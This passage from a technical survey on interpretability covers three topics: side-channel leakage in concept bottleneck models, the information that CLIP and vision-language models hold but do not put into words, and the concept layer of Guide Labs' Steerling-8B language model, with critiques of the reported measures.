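Marcou and colleagues also enlarged the residual to 500 values on the bird task. Without the extra training term, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy. The concept scores were about as good as before, but the answer no longer depended much on them. With the extra term, corrections worked as well as they had with 20 values, and accuracy passed 90% once all the concepts were correct.

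### Comparing answers with and without the side channel

Debot and Marra measure reliance by running the same model in two modes. The default mode uses the side channel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces its content with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is

SIS = the share of inputs on which both modes give the same answer

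so a score of 100% means that the side channel never changes an answer. The score is an estimate from test data. With 1,000 test inputs, the bound that Debot and Marra use puts the true value within about 4 points of the measured one with 95% confidence (their own worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow).

Havasi and colleagues had used a different measure, the completeness score:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

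This is the information the concepts give about the answer, as a share of what the concepts and the input give together. In the A-and-B example it is one bit out of two, or 0.5. To estimate it, they switch the side channel off by having a small network guess its content from the concepts. Debot and Marra object that a model can score well even if its answers depend entirely on the side channel, as long as the concepts contain the same information. The table shows the difference in the A-and-B example, giving the accuracy after each way of switching the side channel off.

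| How the model works | Content guessed from A | Content held constant |
|---|---|---|
| A from the concept, B from the side channel | 50% | 50% |
| Whole class from the side channel, A ignored | 50% | 25% |

The two models look identical when the small network guesses the content. Holding the content constant distinguishes them, because the model that ignores A then gives the same answer every time. Completeness is therefore a better measure of the vocabulary than of what the model uses.

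Debot and Marra compared five designs on two tasks. In the first, models judged from photographs of celebrities whether a person was male, young or attractive, using concepts such as blond hair that don't settle the answer. In the second, they added two handwritten digits, using concepts that identify the digits and therefore determine the sum. To prevent leakage, all the models passed on only a yes or no for each concept. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels in both tasks, even though a sufficiently flexible model didn't need one for addition.

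They then added a training penalty equal to β times the difference between the two modes' predicted probabilities. The result for the additions depended on the model's final step.

| Design | Final step | With the penalty, on additions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | Neural network | Accurate and independent |
| Concept embedding model | Neural network | Accurate and independent |
| Linear residual model | Linear layer | One or the other |
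| Deep concept reasoner | A logic rule written for each input | One or the other |
| Concept memory reasoner | A rule picked from a learned set | One or the other, until given better rules |

A linear layer cannot work out the sum from the digits, so the side channel has to supply combinations of them. Debot and Marra give the simpler case of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. The side channel can carry "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", which the linear layer only has to add. The side channel in such a model is full of information about named concepts. A readable final layer may thus push more of the decision into the side channel, which people cannot read. The memory reasoner could in principle avoid this, because a set of rules can express the sums. It failed to learn suitable rules, but became nearly perfect on both measures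 when Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree.

On the celebrity photographs, a larger penalty increased independence but reduced accuracy, and the developer could choose the balance. The loss of accuracy was sometimes tiny, as with the most accurate linear model, which reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted the largest weights for "young", many of which had been on unnamed units, to concepts such as grey hair, and it made models more responsive to corrections. It worked better than two earlier methods that encourage a model to use its concepts, one of which switches the side channel off at random during training.

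Part of the improvement may come from how Debot and Marra measured it. Models with the penalty learned a suitable constant for the bottleneck mode, while the others received the average content of their side channels, a value that had not appeared in training. An unfamiliar value can change a model's answers even if the side channel carries little information. The score also needs a baseline on yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "young" for 80% of faces, a bottleneck mode that always answers "young" will agree with it 80% of the time.

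### Looking for named concepts in the side channel

Another test is to train a classifier to predict the named concepts from the side channel alone. If it succeeds, the side channel repeats some of the information in the named concepts, but the final layer may not use it. If it fails, the side channel may still determine most answers through information that has no name. Researchers therefore also need to change the named concepts and check how the model's answer responds.

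*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes testing whether a model's residual contains concept information by setting the concepts to wrong values on purpose. If the vocabulary is complete, accuracy should then fall to about chance, and a model that stays above chance must be getting the information from its residual. Setting the concepts to their true values is not enough, since the paper reports that this can improve a model's answers even when the residual contains a lot of concept information. With an incomplete vocabulary, the wrong-value test is harder to interpret, because a residual that carries only unnamed features would also keep accuracy above chance.

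Correcting only some concepts can also make the model's answer worse, even if correcting all of them would give a good one. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that users will rarely check every concept, so the answer after a few corrections matters most. A final layer may learn to compensate for the model's usual mistakes. For instance, the side channel might signal that the model has probably misread concept A, and the final layer might then reverse A's value. If a user corrects A while the signal stays on, the final layer reverses the right value into a wrong one. The team, which includes Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that his two conditions for benign leakage don't rule this out. One condition can hold exactly and the other almost exactly while corrections increase the squared error by an arbitrarily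 large amount.

They trained models on birds with 80 different vocabularies of 50 concepts each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the error was higher than before any correction. They then penalised

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

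during training, which lowered the share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. These shares count any increase, however slight. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the largest increase averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 by which full correction raised the error of models trained without either term. Vocabularies that missed more information led to more harm.

### Disclosure or display?

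Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a form of leakage because they also let information from outside the vocabulary reach the answer. Havasi and colleagues recommend adding a side channel even if nobody can interpret its content, because it keeps the extra information out of the concept scores and lets users decide whether to include it. Users can also inspect the channel's units and add any that match a human concept to the vocabulary. A later section discusses how to find words for the others.

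Being able to leave out the side channel is of little use, however, if the concepts can't produce a reasonable answer by themselves, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they can. The bird model with 500 residual values had accurate concept scores that hardly affected its answers. A reader who saw only those scores would have been as badly misled as by leakage. The label "side channel" is therefore informative only alongside a measurement of how much the concepts affect the answers when the channel's content is held constant. Accurate concepts and a high completeness score can't replace that measurement, because a model can have both even if its answers don't depend on the concepts.

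A doctor could also use the two modes to check an individual diagnosis, by comparing the model's answers with and without the side channel. If the answers match, the listed findings are enough for that diagnosis, even if the model reached it in another way. If they differ, the side channel changed the answer, and the doctor knows to look further.

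## What do models trained on captions know that captions do not say?

CLIP and other language-supervised models have room for unnamed features even without a side channel added by a designer, because nobody ties the numbers in their activations to particular words. The captions only influence what training rewards. If captions leave out some property of a picture, the model may never learn it, or may learn it in a form that a given list of words cannot express. A language model that receives the picture's activations may also fail to use a property they contain. Reading the same model in several ways helps distinguish these cases.

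### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP learns by contrastive training, which works as follows.

1. Take a batch of pictures with their captions.
2. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. Scale every list so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Compare every picture with every caption by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives a similarity score for each pair.
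4. Adjust both networks so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the others, and each caption scores higher with its own picture.

For picture i, the error is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly the probabilities react to small differences in similarity. Training adds the same kind of error for each caption.

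To choose "our dog on the beach" over "a cat on a sofa" and "a dog in the snow", the model has to recognise both dogs and beaches. Recognising the state of the tide doesn't help, because no caption mentions it, but it does little harm. Suppose the picture's list is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for everything captions mention and the second for the tide. The captions all have zero in the second place, so including the tide multiplies all their scores for this picture by 0.8. Their order stays the same, and a smaller τ can restore the original probabilities. Earlier layers have even more freedom to record the tide, because the error depends on them only through the final list.

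Models trained on captions tend to favour objects over other properties, which *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces to captions containing less information than pictures. But these models also learn much that captions leave out. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, reports that contrastive training alone produced excellent features for estimating depth and tracking objects, though in the middle layers and not at the output. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that how similarly a vision network represents two pictures depends partly on the camera model and the amount of JPEG compression, which have names but rarely appear in captions.

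### Prompts and trained classifiers

Researchers can use CLIP to classify a picture by matching it with a sentence for each class, or they can train a linear classifier on CLIP's activations using labelled examples. Both methods use the same image network, so a difference in their results cannot be due to something that network failed to learn.

The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used both methods on 27 datasets. The table gives four results for one of its larger models.

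| Task | Matching sentences | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 75.3% | 83.9% |
| Aircraft models | 36.1% | 69.4% |
| Number of objects in a scene | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| Distance to the nearest car | 23.1% | 64.7% |

The last task has four possible answers, so the sentences did no better than guessing, although the activations contained a good deal of information about distance. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, while the sentences were used without any. The gap is 33 points even for aircraft models, which all have names. The comparison therefore shows how much information the sentences miss, but not that this information has no name.

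*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows more exactly where one such loss occurs. CLIP often fails to tell "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball", even though each sentence contains every word needed for the right answer. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify which colour belonged to which object, using either the image activations or the text activations alone. Both kinds succeeded. The information is lost only when CLIP compares the picture with the sentence, apparently because its image and text networks store it in ways that do not match.

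### Rewriting a picture as a sum of words

A stricter test of what words can express is to replace the picture's activation with a combination of words and see what still works. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, leaving out near-duplicates. CLIP's text network turns each of them into a list of numbers. For each picture, SpLiCE then looks for a few words whose lists add up to the picture's own, by minimising

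‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the picture's activation, C holds the lists for all 15,000 words and phrases, and w holds the weight given to each. The weights cannot be negative, because "minus tiger" means little to a reader. The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the picture, and the second pushes most weights to zero. Before fitting the weights, the method subtracts the average picture and the average word, because CLIP keeps pictures and text in separate regions.

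The table shows how well CLIP classified pictures by matching them with class names, before and after SpLiCE replaced each activation with a sum of 20 to 35 words.

| Dataset | Original activation | Sum of words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

Replacing activations with sums of words preserves most of the accuracy but loses much of the original activation. The sums of words classified pictures much better than sums of random directions did, but were often no closer to the original activations. The tide example shows how this can happen. If a sum of words replaces (0.8, 0.6) with (1, 0), the similarity between the old list and the new one is only 0.8, but the captions keep their order. Matching pictures with class names cannot detect the loss of information that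 the class names don't describe.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original activations and applied them to the sums of words. On MIT States, which contains photographs of objects in different conditions, accuracy stayed at 88.3% with about seven words per picture. But these categories have names too, so this test could also miss the loss of a feature such as the camera model.

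With 512 words per picture, the sums recovered all of CLIP's accuracy on three datasets. This is weaker evidence for the vocabulary than it seems, because the activation has only 512 numbers, and nonsense words probably could have done about as well, as in linear bottlenecks.

Some of what SpLiCE loses does have a name, but the name isn't in its vocabulary. ImageNet contains many animals such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck whose name is too long for a vocabulary of one- and two-word phrases. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. In other cases, SpLiCE can combine words it already has. It described curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is close to how a person might describe them.

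Bhalla and colleagues attribute the rest to "non-semantic" information, such as lighting and camera position. What Ramos and colleagues found makes that a plausible guess about part of the remainder, but the method identifies the remainder only by subtraction, so it could equally contain features that would help with some other task. The distinction between semantic and non-semantic information is also not very clear, because some of SpLiCE's own descriptions include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

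### Training without captions

If captions taught vision networks features that pictures alone could not, a network trained without captions should do worse on questions about pictures. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* with 2 billion web pictures. They trained CLIP models on the pictures with their captions, and other models on the pictures alone. The picture-only models learned mainly by producing similar activations for different views of the same picture, such as two crops. They then froze each vision network, connected it to the same language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures.

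The table gives the scores of three vision networks, each with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on four groups of questions. The network in the last row was trained only on pictures of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. Its training repeated these pictures so that each network was trained on 2 billion pictures, counting repeats.

| Training data | General | Knowledge | Charts and text | Visual detail | Average |
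|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Pictures only | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| Charts and documents only | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

Captions mainly helped with charts and text, and training on the right pictures could make up for not having captions. Fan and colleagues did not give CLIP the same selection of charts and documents, so the last row does not compare the two methods on equal terms. But larger picture-only networks trained on the whole collection caught up without any selection. CLIP hardly improved beyond 3 billion parameters, while the picture-only networks kept improving and had a higher average score from 5 billion. SigLIP2, the strongest caption-trained model in the paper, still scored 62.0 against 59.9 for the best picture-only network, but SigLIP2 had seen more than five times as many pictures.

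Captions matter more when there is less data. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares two smaller networks of the same design, trained on the same 10 million pictures. The one trained with captions scored 9.3 points higher on fine-grained recognition, which means telling similar categories apart. People have already named these categories, so captions help the network learn distinctions that it might otherwise need far more pictures to find.

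A network trained only on pictures can learn useful features, but it needs labelled examples or training with a language model to connect them to words. Captions provide that connection. The table gives little evidence that captions stop a network from learning visual detail, since the difference is 1.4 points.

### When the answer has to be in words

Vision-language models connect a vision network to a language model, which answers questions about pictures in text. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their own vision networks. They used four frozen vision networks, each connected to the language model Vicuna, and tasks that depend on looking and require almost no knowledge.

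In one task, a dot marks a point in the first picture, and the model must choose which of four dots in the second picture marks the same point. The direct read-out compares the vision network's activations at the dots and picks the dot with the most similar activations. Only depth required training. The table gives the results for CLIP and the model's answers when the picture was blank.

| Task | Direct read-out | Answer in words | Blank picture |
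|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Same point in the same scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Part with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Which object is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

Seeing the picture hardly helped, except with art style. Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. Direct read-outs from later layers, including those of the language model, worked about as well as before, so the information was still there. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the vision network, the language model and the connection between them separately, changing the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gain, because it had been receiving the information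 without using it.

CLIP may also have lost some detail before that stage. In the direct read-out for the same point in the same scene, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, scored 81.9% and CLIP scored 53.2%. But the two networks learned from different pictures, and CLIP may keep such detail in its middle layers, as Meta's network does. DINOv2's advantage also disappeared when the answer had to be in words, and it scored 17.0%.

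These models were fairly weak even in 2025, but newer ones have the same problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families. On a counting task that the models failed, classifiers could recover the exact number of objects of each colour from the frozen vision networks and, for one Qwen model, also from the data that the language model received. Numbers and colours have familiar names, so a missing word cannot explain this failure.

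Language models can sometimes make good use of the image activations they receive. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) weakened these activations by preventing parts of the picture from exchanging information inside the vision network, and the language model largely compensated. Language models can evidently do some visual processing themselves, at least when the task is to identify something that has a name.

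### Does a name help?

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models do worse with things that lack a name. They sorted marked points on photographs of objects into those with a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, and those without one, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet. They also compared stars and circles with random squiggles, celebrities with computer-generated faces, and paintings whose artist the model recognised with paintings whose artist it did not. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had to pick the match from four options.

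| Material | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | Direct read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts, named | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts, unnamed | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Shapes, named | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Shapes, unnamed | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Faces, known | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Faces, unknown | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Art style, known artist | 72.0% | 73.0% | 68.2% |
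| Art style, unknown artist | 47.8% | 37.2% | 51.2% |

The model did better with names every time. Written reasoning helped it match named parts, since it could write "nose cone" for both pictures and compare the words. Reasoning made it worse at matching squiggles. A smaller model in the same family described one squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and then chose the wrong match because of it.

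But the named and unnamed material also differed in familiarity and appearance. A star is more familiar than a squiggle, and two squiggles look more alike than a star and a circle do. The direct read-out was also worse for unnamed material, so some of the difficulty arose before the model had to answer. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the smallest InternVL3.5 model, for which the gap between the read-out and the better of the two kinds of answer was larger for named parts than for unnamed ones.

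A stronger test keeps the shapes and gives them names. Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models names for ten squiggles, using exercises that each showed a single picture so that the models did not practise matching across pictures. The names were ordinary nouns such as "brick", human names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

| Accuracy at matching squiggles | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
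|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| After learning random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| After learning human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| After learning ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

After the training, Qwen's written reasoning matched one "brick" with another. Names gave it a method that worked, though the lessons also gave both models practice at telling these ten shapes apart, and the direct read-outs improved too. Qwen could also learn to match shapes it had no names for. When the researchers trained the same model directly on 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures, it matched new squiggles of similar complexity with 98.7% accuracy and simple mazes, which were not in its training, with 99%. This training also improved its matching of object parts in photographs, but more for named parts (from 36.6% to 52.3%) than for unnamed ones (from 32.4% to 38.1%).

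Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes that missing names explain why such models contain information that their answers don't reflect. Shahgir and colleagues compared activations directly at the marked points, but the model has to find those points itself. The matching squiggles are also exact copies, so they are easy to compare even at the output of the vision network. Zhang therefore trained a classifier on the activation at the one position where the model gives its answer.

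Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the squiggle questions correctly, and this classifier answered 64%. Both scored higher on named shapes of matching size and line width, but the gap between them differed by only 1.8 points from the gap for squiggles. The model could name the marked shape and could find a named shape among the options. Its success rates on those two steps suggest it should have got about 82% of the named shapes right, but it got 63%. Names therefore improve the model's answers without making it better at using what it has already worked out.

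In both studies, named shapes were easier, but the findings differ on whether unused information is a problem specific to unnamed shapes. The tests are not quite comparable, because Zhang looked only at immediate answers, while Shahgir and colleagues also tested written reasoning. Written reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 54.1% to 97.3% on named shapes, almost closing the gap, so a name may help most when the model can write it down.

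Zhang also tested whether the model was using the signal the classifier had found. Removing it from the activation, or making it up to four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A classifier can therefore find information that the model does not use to answer, at least not in the form the classifier reads.

On photographs of real objects, the loss happens earlier. The activations for the pictures contained information about matching parts, but it never reached the position where the model answers. Zhang traced the comparison between pictures to 32 of Qwen's attention heads, components that move information between positions. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 examples raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend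 on choosing those particular heads. In both cases, the model learned to use visual detail it already had, without anyone inventing a word for it.

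## How does a language model built on 33,000 named concepts handle the rest?

Guide Labs took the opposite approach from CLIP's with Steerling-8B, a language model released in 2026. It placed a layer of named concepts between the network and its output words, and trained the model with that layer from the start. The vocabulary has 33,732 concepts, about seven times as many as the longest list of phrases used for ImageNet. A language model still needs much that no such list covers, so the designers also had to decide where to put the rest.

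Nearly all the evidence comes from the model's developer, Guide Labs, which now sells a platform built on the model. Most of it is in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. However, the paper also reports results unfavorable to the design, and some of these are more informative than the headline figures.

### Filling in blanks

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks. Training hides a random share of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, and the model guesses them from the others. To write, Steerling starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full, then starts the next block. Most other language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because a concept usually spans several words, but the concept layer also works in a left-to-right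 model.

### Where the names come from

No team could label enough text by hand for a vocabulary this size, so Guide Labs had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The team sorted the tags into 80,000 groups and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. A smaller model used the finished list to label 11 billion passages of training text. A label means that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but doesn't show where, and a missing label doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

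Guide Labs also checked whether the names make sense to people. Nine people saw the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. In 55% of their responses they said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they said the words did not. In a second round, people rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The names therefore seem to describe the groups of words reasonably well, though some of the groups are themselves unclear.

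### Three parts that always add up

For each token, Steerling's network produces an activation h of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, h goes straight to an output layer that gives every possible token a score. Steerling first divides it:

h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum of directions, one for each named concept, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabeled concepts, whose directions the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u. Unlike earlier side-channel designs, Steerling has two channels for unnamed information, u, which is made of separate units, and ε, which is undivided.

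The output layer computes weighted sums, so the score of each token divides exactly among the three parts. If w is the output layer's list of weights for a token, then

score = w·k + w·u + w·ε

Suppose "Wiley", the name of a publisher, gets a score of 6 in a sentence about textbooks. Known concepts such as academic publishing might contribute 3, unknown concepts 2 and the residual 1. Each of the first two figures is the exact sum of contributions from individual concepts.

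The residual is what remains of h after the other two parts are subtracted, so, as the paper notes, the three parts add up to h no matter what the concept scores are. Unless someone changes a concept or removes the residual, the model writes exactly what it would write if the output layer read h directly. The concepts are on the path from input to answer, but they restrict the model only as far as training discourages it from relying on the residual.

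### Training each part to do its job

The model learns mainly by guessing hidden tokens, and three further penalties shape the concept layer. The concept loss turns the scores at individual tokens into the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the concept's scores at the n hidden tokens, and compares the result with the passage's label. Two tokens with a score of 0.5 each give a probability of 0.75.

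Guide Labs computes the reconstruction loss by subtracting from h the directions of all the concepts labelled as present, then taking the squared distance between the remainder and the unknown part. This trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the named concepts don't.

The independence loss is meant to stop the unknown part from repeating the known part. It penalises covariance between the numbers in k and those in u, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. This detects only linear overlap. Suppose a known value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and an unknown value is 1, 0 and 1 in the same three cases. The known value completely determines the unknown one, yet their covariance is zero. The paper defends the linear measure because token scores are themselves sums of the parts. That is a fair argument about how the scores are divided among the parts, but a low penalty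 still doesn't show that the unknown part contains no information about named concepts.

Two more measures keep the model from bypassing the named concepts. Residual dropout randomly deletes some of the residual during training, so the model cannot rely on it. Training also replaces the predicted concept scores with the true labels, always at first and half the time later. Otherwise, training the model to predict tokens could cause leakage, as joint training does in image models.

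In small trial models, phasing out the true labels completely did not change accuracy, but the concepts' meanings matched their names less closely. Guide Labs had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its name. The average rating stalled near 2.6 without true labels and reached about 3.7 with them.

### What happens without the residual

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through known and unknown concepts. It reported that such models performed almost as well as ordinary ones. The later paper's results were less encouraging, and Guide Labs kept the residual. In trial models with about 1.5 billion parameters, removing it made the model worse at predicting hidden tokens throughout training. On HellaSwag,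 a test that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, accuracy levelled off near 0.31 without the residual, compared with 0.36 with it. Random guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

The trial models showed no measurable gain from having five unknown concepts for every known one instead of three. This may be because Guide Labs, to save memory, builds all the unknown directions from the same 256 basic ones. However many unknown concepts there are, their sum can vary along at most 256 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Steerling and 2,304 in the trial models. The lack of gain therefore does not necessarily mean that there was nothing left for extra concepts to capture.

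In another trial, Guide Labs gave every unknown concept its own direction instead of a compressed one. The concepts' share of the token scores rose from about 0.80 to about 0.90, while accuracy stayed the same. So with compressed directions, some information that unknown concepts could have carried ends up in the residual. The damage from removing the residual may come partly from this compression, and it does not measure how much a model loses by having to use concepts, let alone named ones.

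### A share that includes the unnamed

Guide Labs calls this share the concept contribution. For each token it is

(|w·k| + |w·u|) / (|w·k| + |w·u| + |w·ε|)

averaged over many predictions, where the bars mean that only the size of each number counts, not its sign. In the "Wiley" example it is (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83. In Steerling it rose from 0.62 to about 0.85 during the main stage of training, and to 0.876 after a second stage. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the announcement of the model, likewise puts the figure at over 84%.

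The formula counts unknown concepts as well as named ones, so this figure doesn't measure the share of the model's output that passes through human concepts. If named concepts contributed nothing to "Wiley" and unknown ones contributed 5, the result would still be 0.83. In the trials, giving the unknown concepts their own directions raised the figure by about 0.10, and removing the residual raises it to 1 by definition, although neither change adds any words to the vocabulary.

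Ignoring the signs can also mislead. Suppose known concepts add 5 to a token's score, unknown concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 2. The concept contribution is 10/12, again 0.83, but the known and unknown concepts cancel out, so the final score of 2 equals the residual's contribution.

The paper's text and tables do not give the share of the known concepts alone. The model's weights are public, so anyone could compute it by keeping only the first of the three terms in the formula's numerator.

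The announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is useful evidence that the residual does not determine most answers. But this test is easier to pass than the trial in which the model had to learn without a residual, because on a benchmark with a few fixed options, the result changes only if a different option ranks first. The test also removes only one of the two unnamed channels. The comparison that Debot and Marra proposed for side channels would hold the unknown concepts constant as well, and count how often the model still chose the same token.

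### What went wrong at full size

Steerling's main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens of text. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, which means the known and unknown parts had begun to carry overlapping information. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two schedules that coincided. By then, training was hiding most of the tokens in each text, up to about 80% on average, and the model was relying more on its own concept scores and less on true labels. The rise did not appear in the small trials. The concept contribution, the best-looking figure, kept increasing over the same period even as named and unnamed information became less clearly separated.

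The model also responded poorly to steering, which here means adding a concept's direction to the activations to make the model write about that concept. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. The paper attributes this to the absence of such additions in training.

Guide Labs tried to fix both problems in a second training stage of 150 billion tokens. It went back to hiding every proportion of the tokens equally often, phased out the true labels, and raised residual dropout from 10% to 30%. It limited each prediction to the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, so a person would have at most 160 to look at. The company also added a penalty for overlap between the residual and the known part. To train the model to respond to steering, the researchers added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept,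 then rewarded the model for activating the concept and for producing words typical of it.

The table shows the concept layer after each stage, including the final one, in which the model learned to follow instructions. "Fit of names" is the rating from 1 to 5 described above.

| Measure | Main training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
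| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Fit of names | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Instruction training undid the repair's improvement in independence and left more overlap than before the repair. Guide Labs suspects this happened because concepts behave differently in conversations, but it has no firm explanation.

The low concept loss, about 0.002, is weak evidence that the model recognises concepts. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage, so a model could get about the same loss without reading the passage, by giving every concept the same chance of about 1 in 4,000. The announcement reports a more informative figure, which is that Steerling detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%.

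For steering, a language model scored 72 randomly chosen concepts on two scales from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
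| Steering after second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model after its main training. Steering brings out the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but it makes the text worse. Even after the extra training, steering's combined score only just matches the score for describing the concept in the prompt.

### Does the cost grow with the model?

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer did not worsen predictions more as models grew. In diffusion models, ten times as much computing power lowered prediction error by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. Guide Labs acknowledges that the larger improvement is probably an artefact of the fixed concept vocabulary, because the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, where it hurts performance considerably, and about 4% in Steerling.

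The computing power listed for training the models with concepts varies by a factor of about 30, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. Extrapolating that far worked fairly well for prediction error (2.72 against a forecast of 2.61). The concept contribution was lower than the forecast based on computing power alone (0.876 against 0.915). The independence loss was better than that forecast (1.55 against 2.16), but worse than the 0.62 from a second forecast that treated model size and amount of text separately. The paper's claim that models become easier to understand as they grow holds for the trend among the small models, but whether it holds for the full-sized one depends on which forecast is used.

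The paper compares the 8-billion-parameter Steerling model with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
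| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of the other models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruction version trails the better ones by around 20 points. Neither figure is an accuracy gap in the sense used for image models. Steerling also had little mathematics and code in its main training data, and a masking schedule that hid too many tokens lowered its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. These differences could account for much of the shortfall, or they could hide a loss in performance caused by the concepts. Because the unknown concepts and the residual were both switched on, even a perfect score would not have shown that 33,732 named concepts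 are enough.

### What turned up among the unknown concepts

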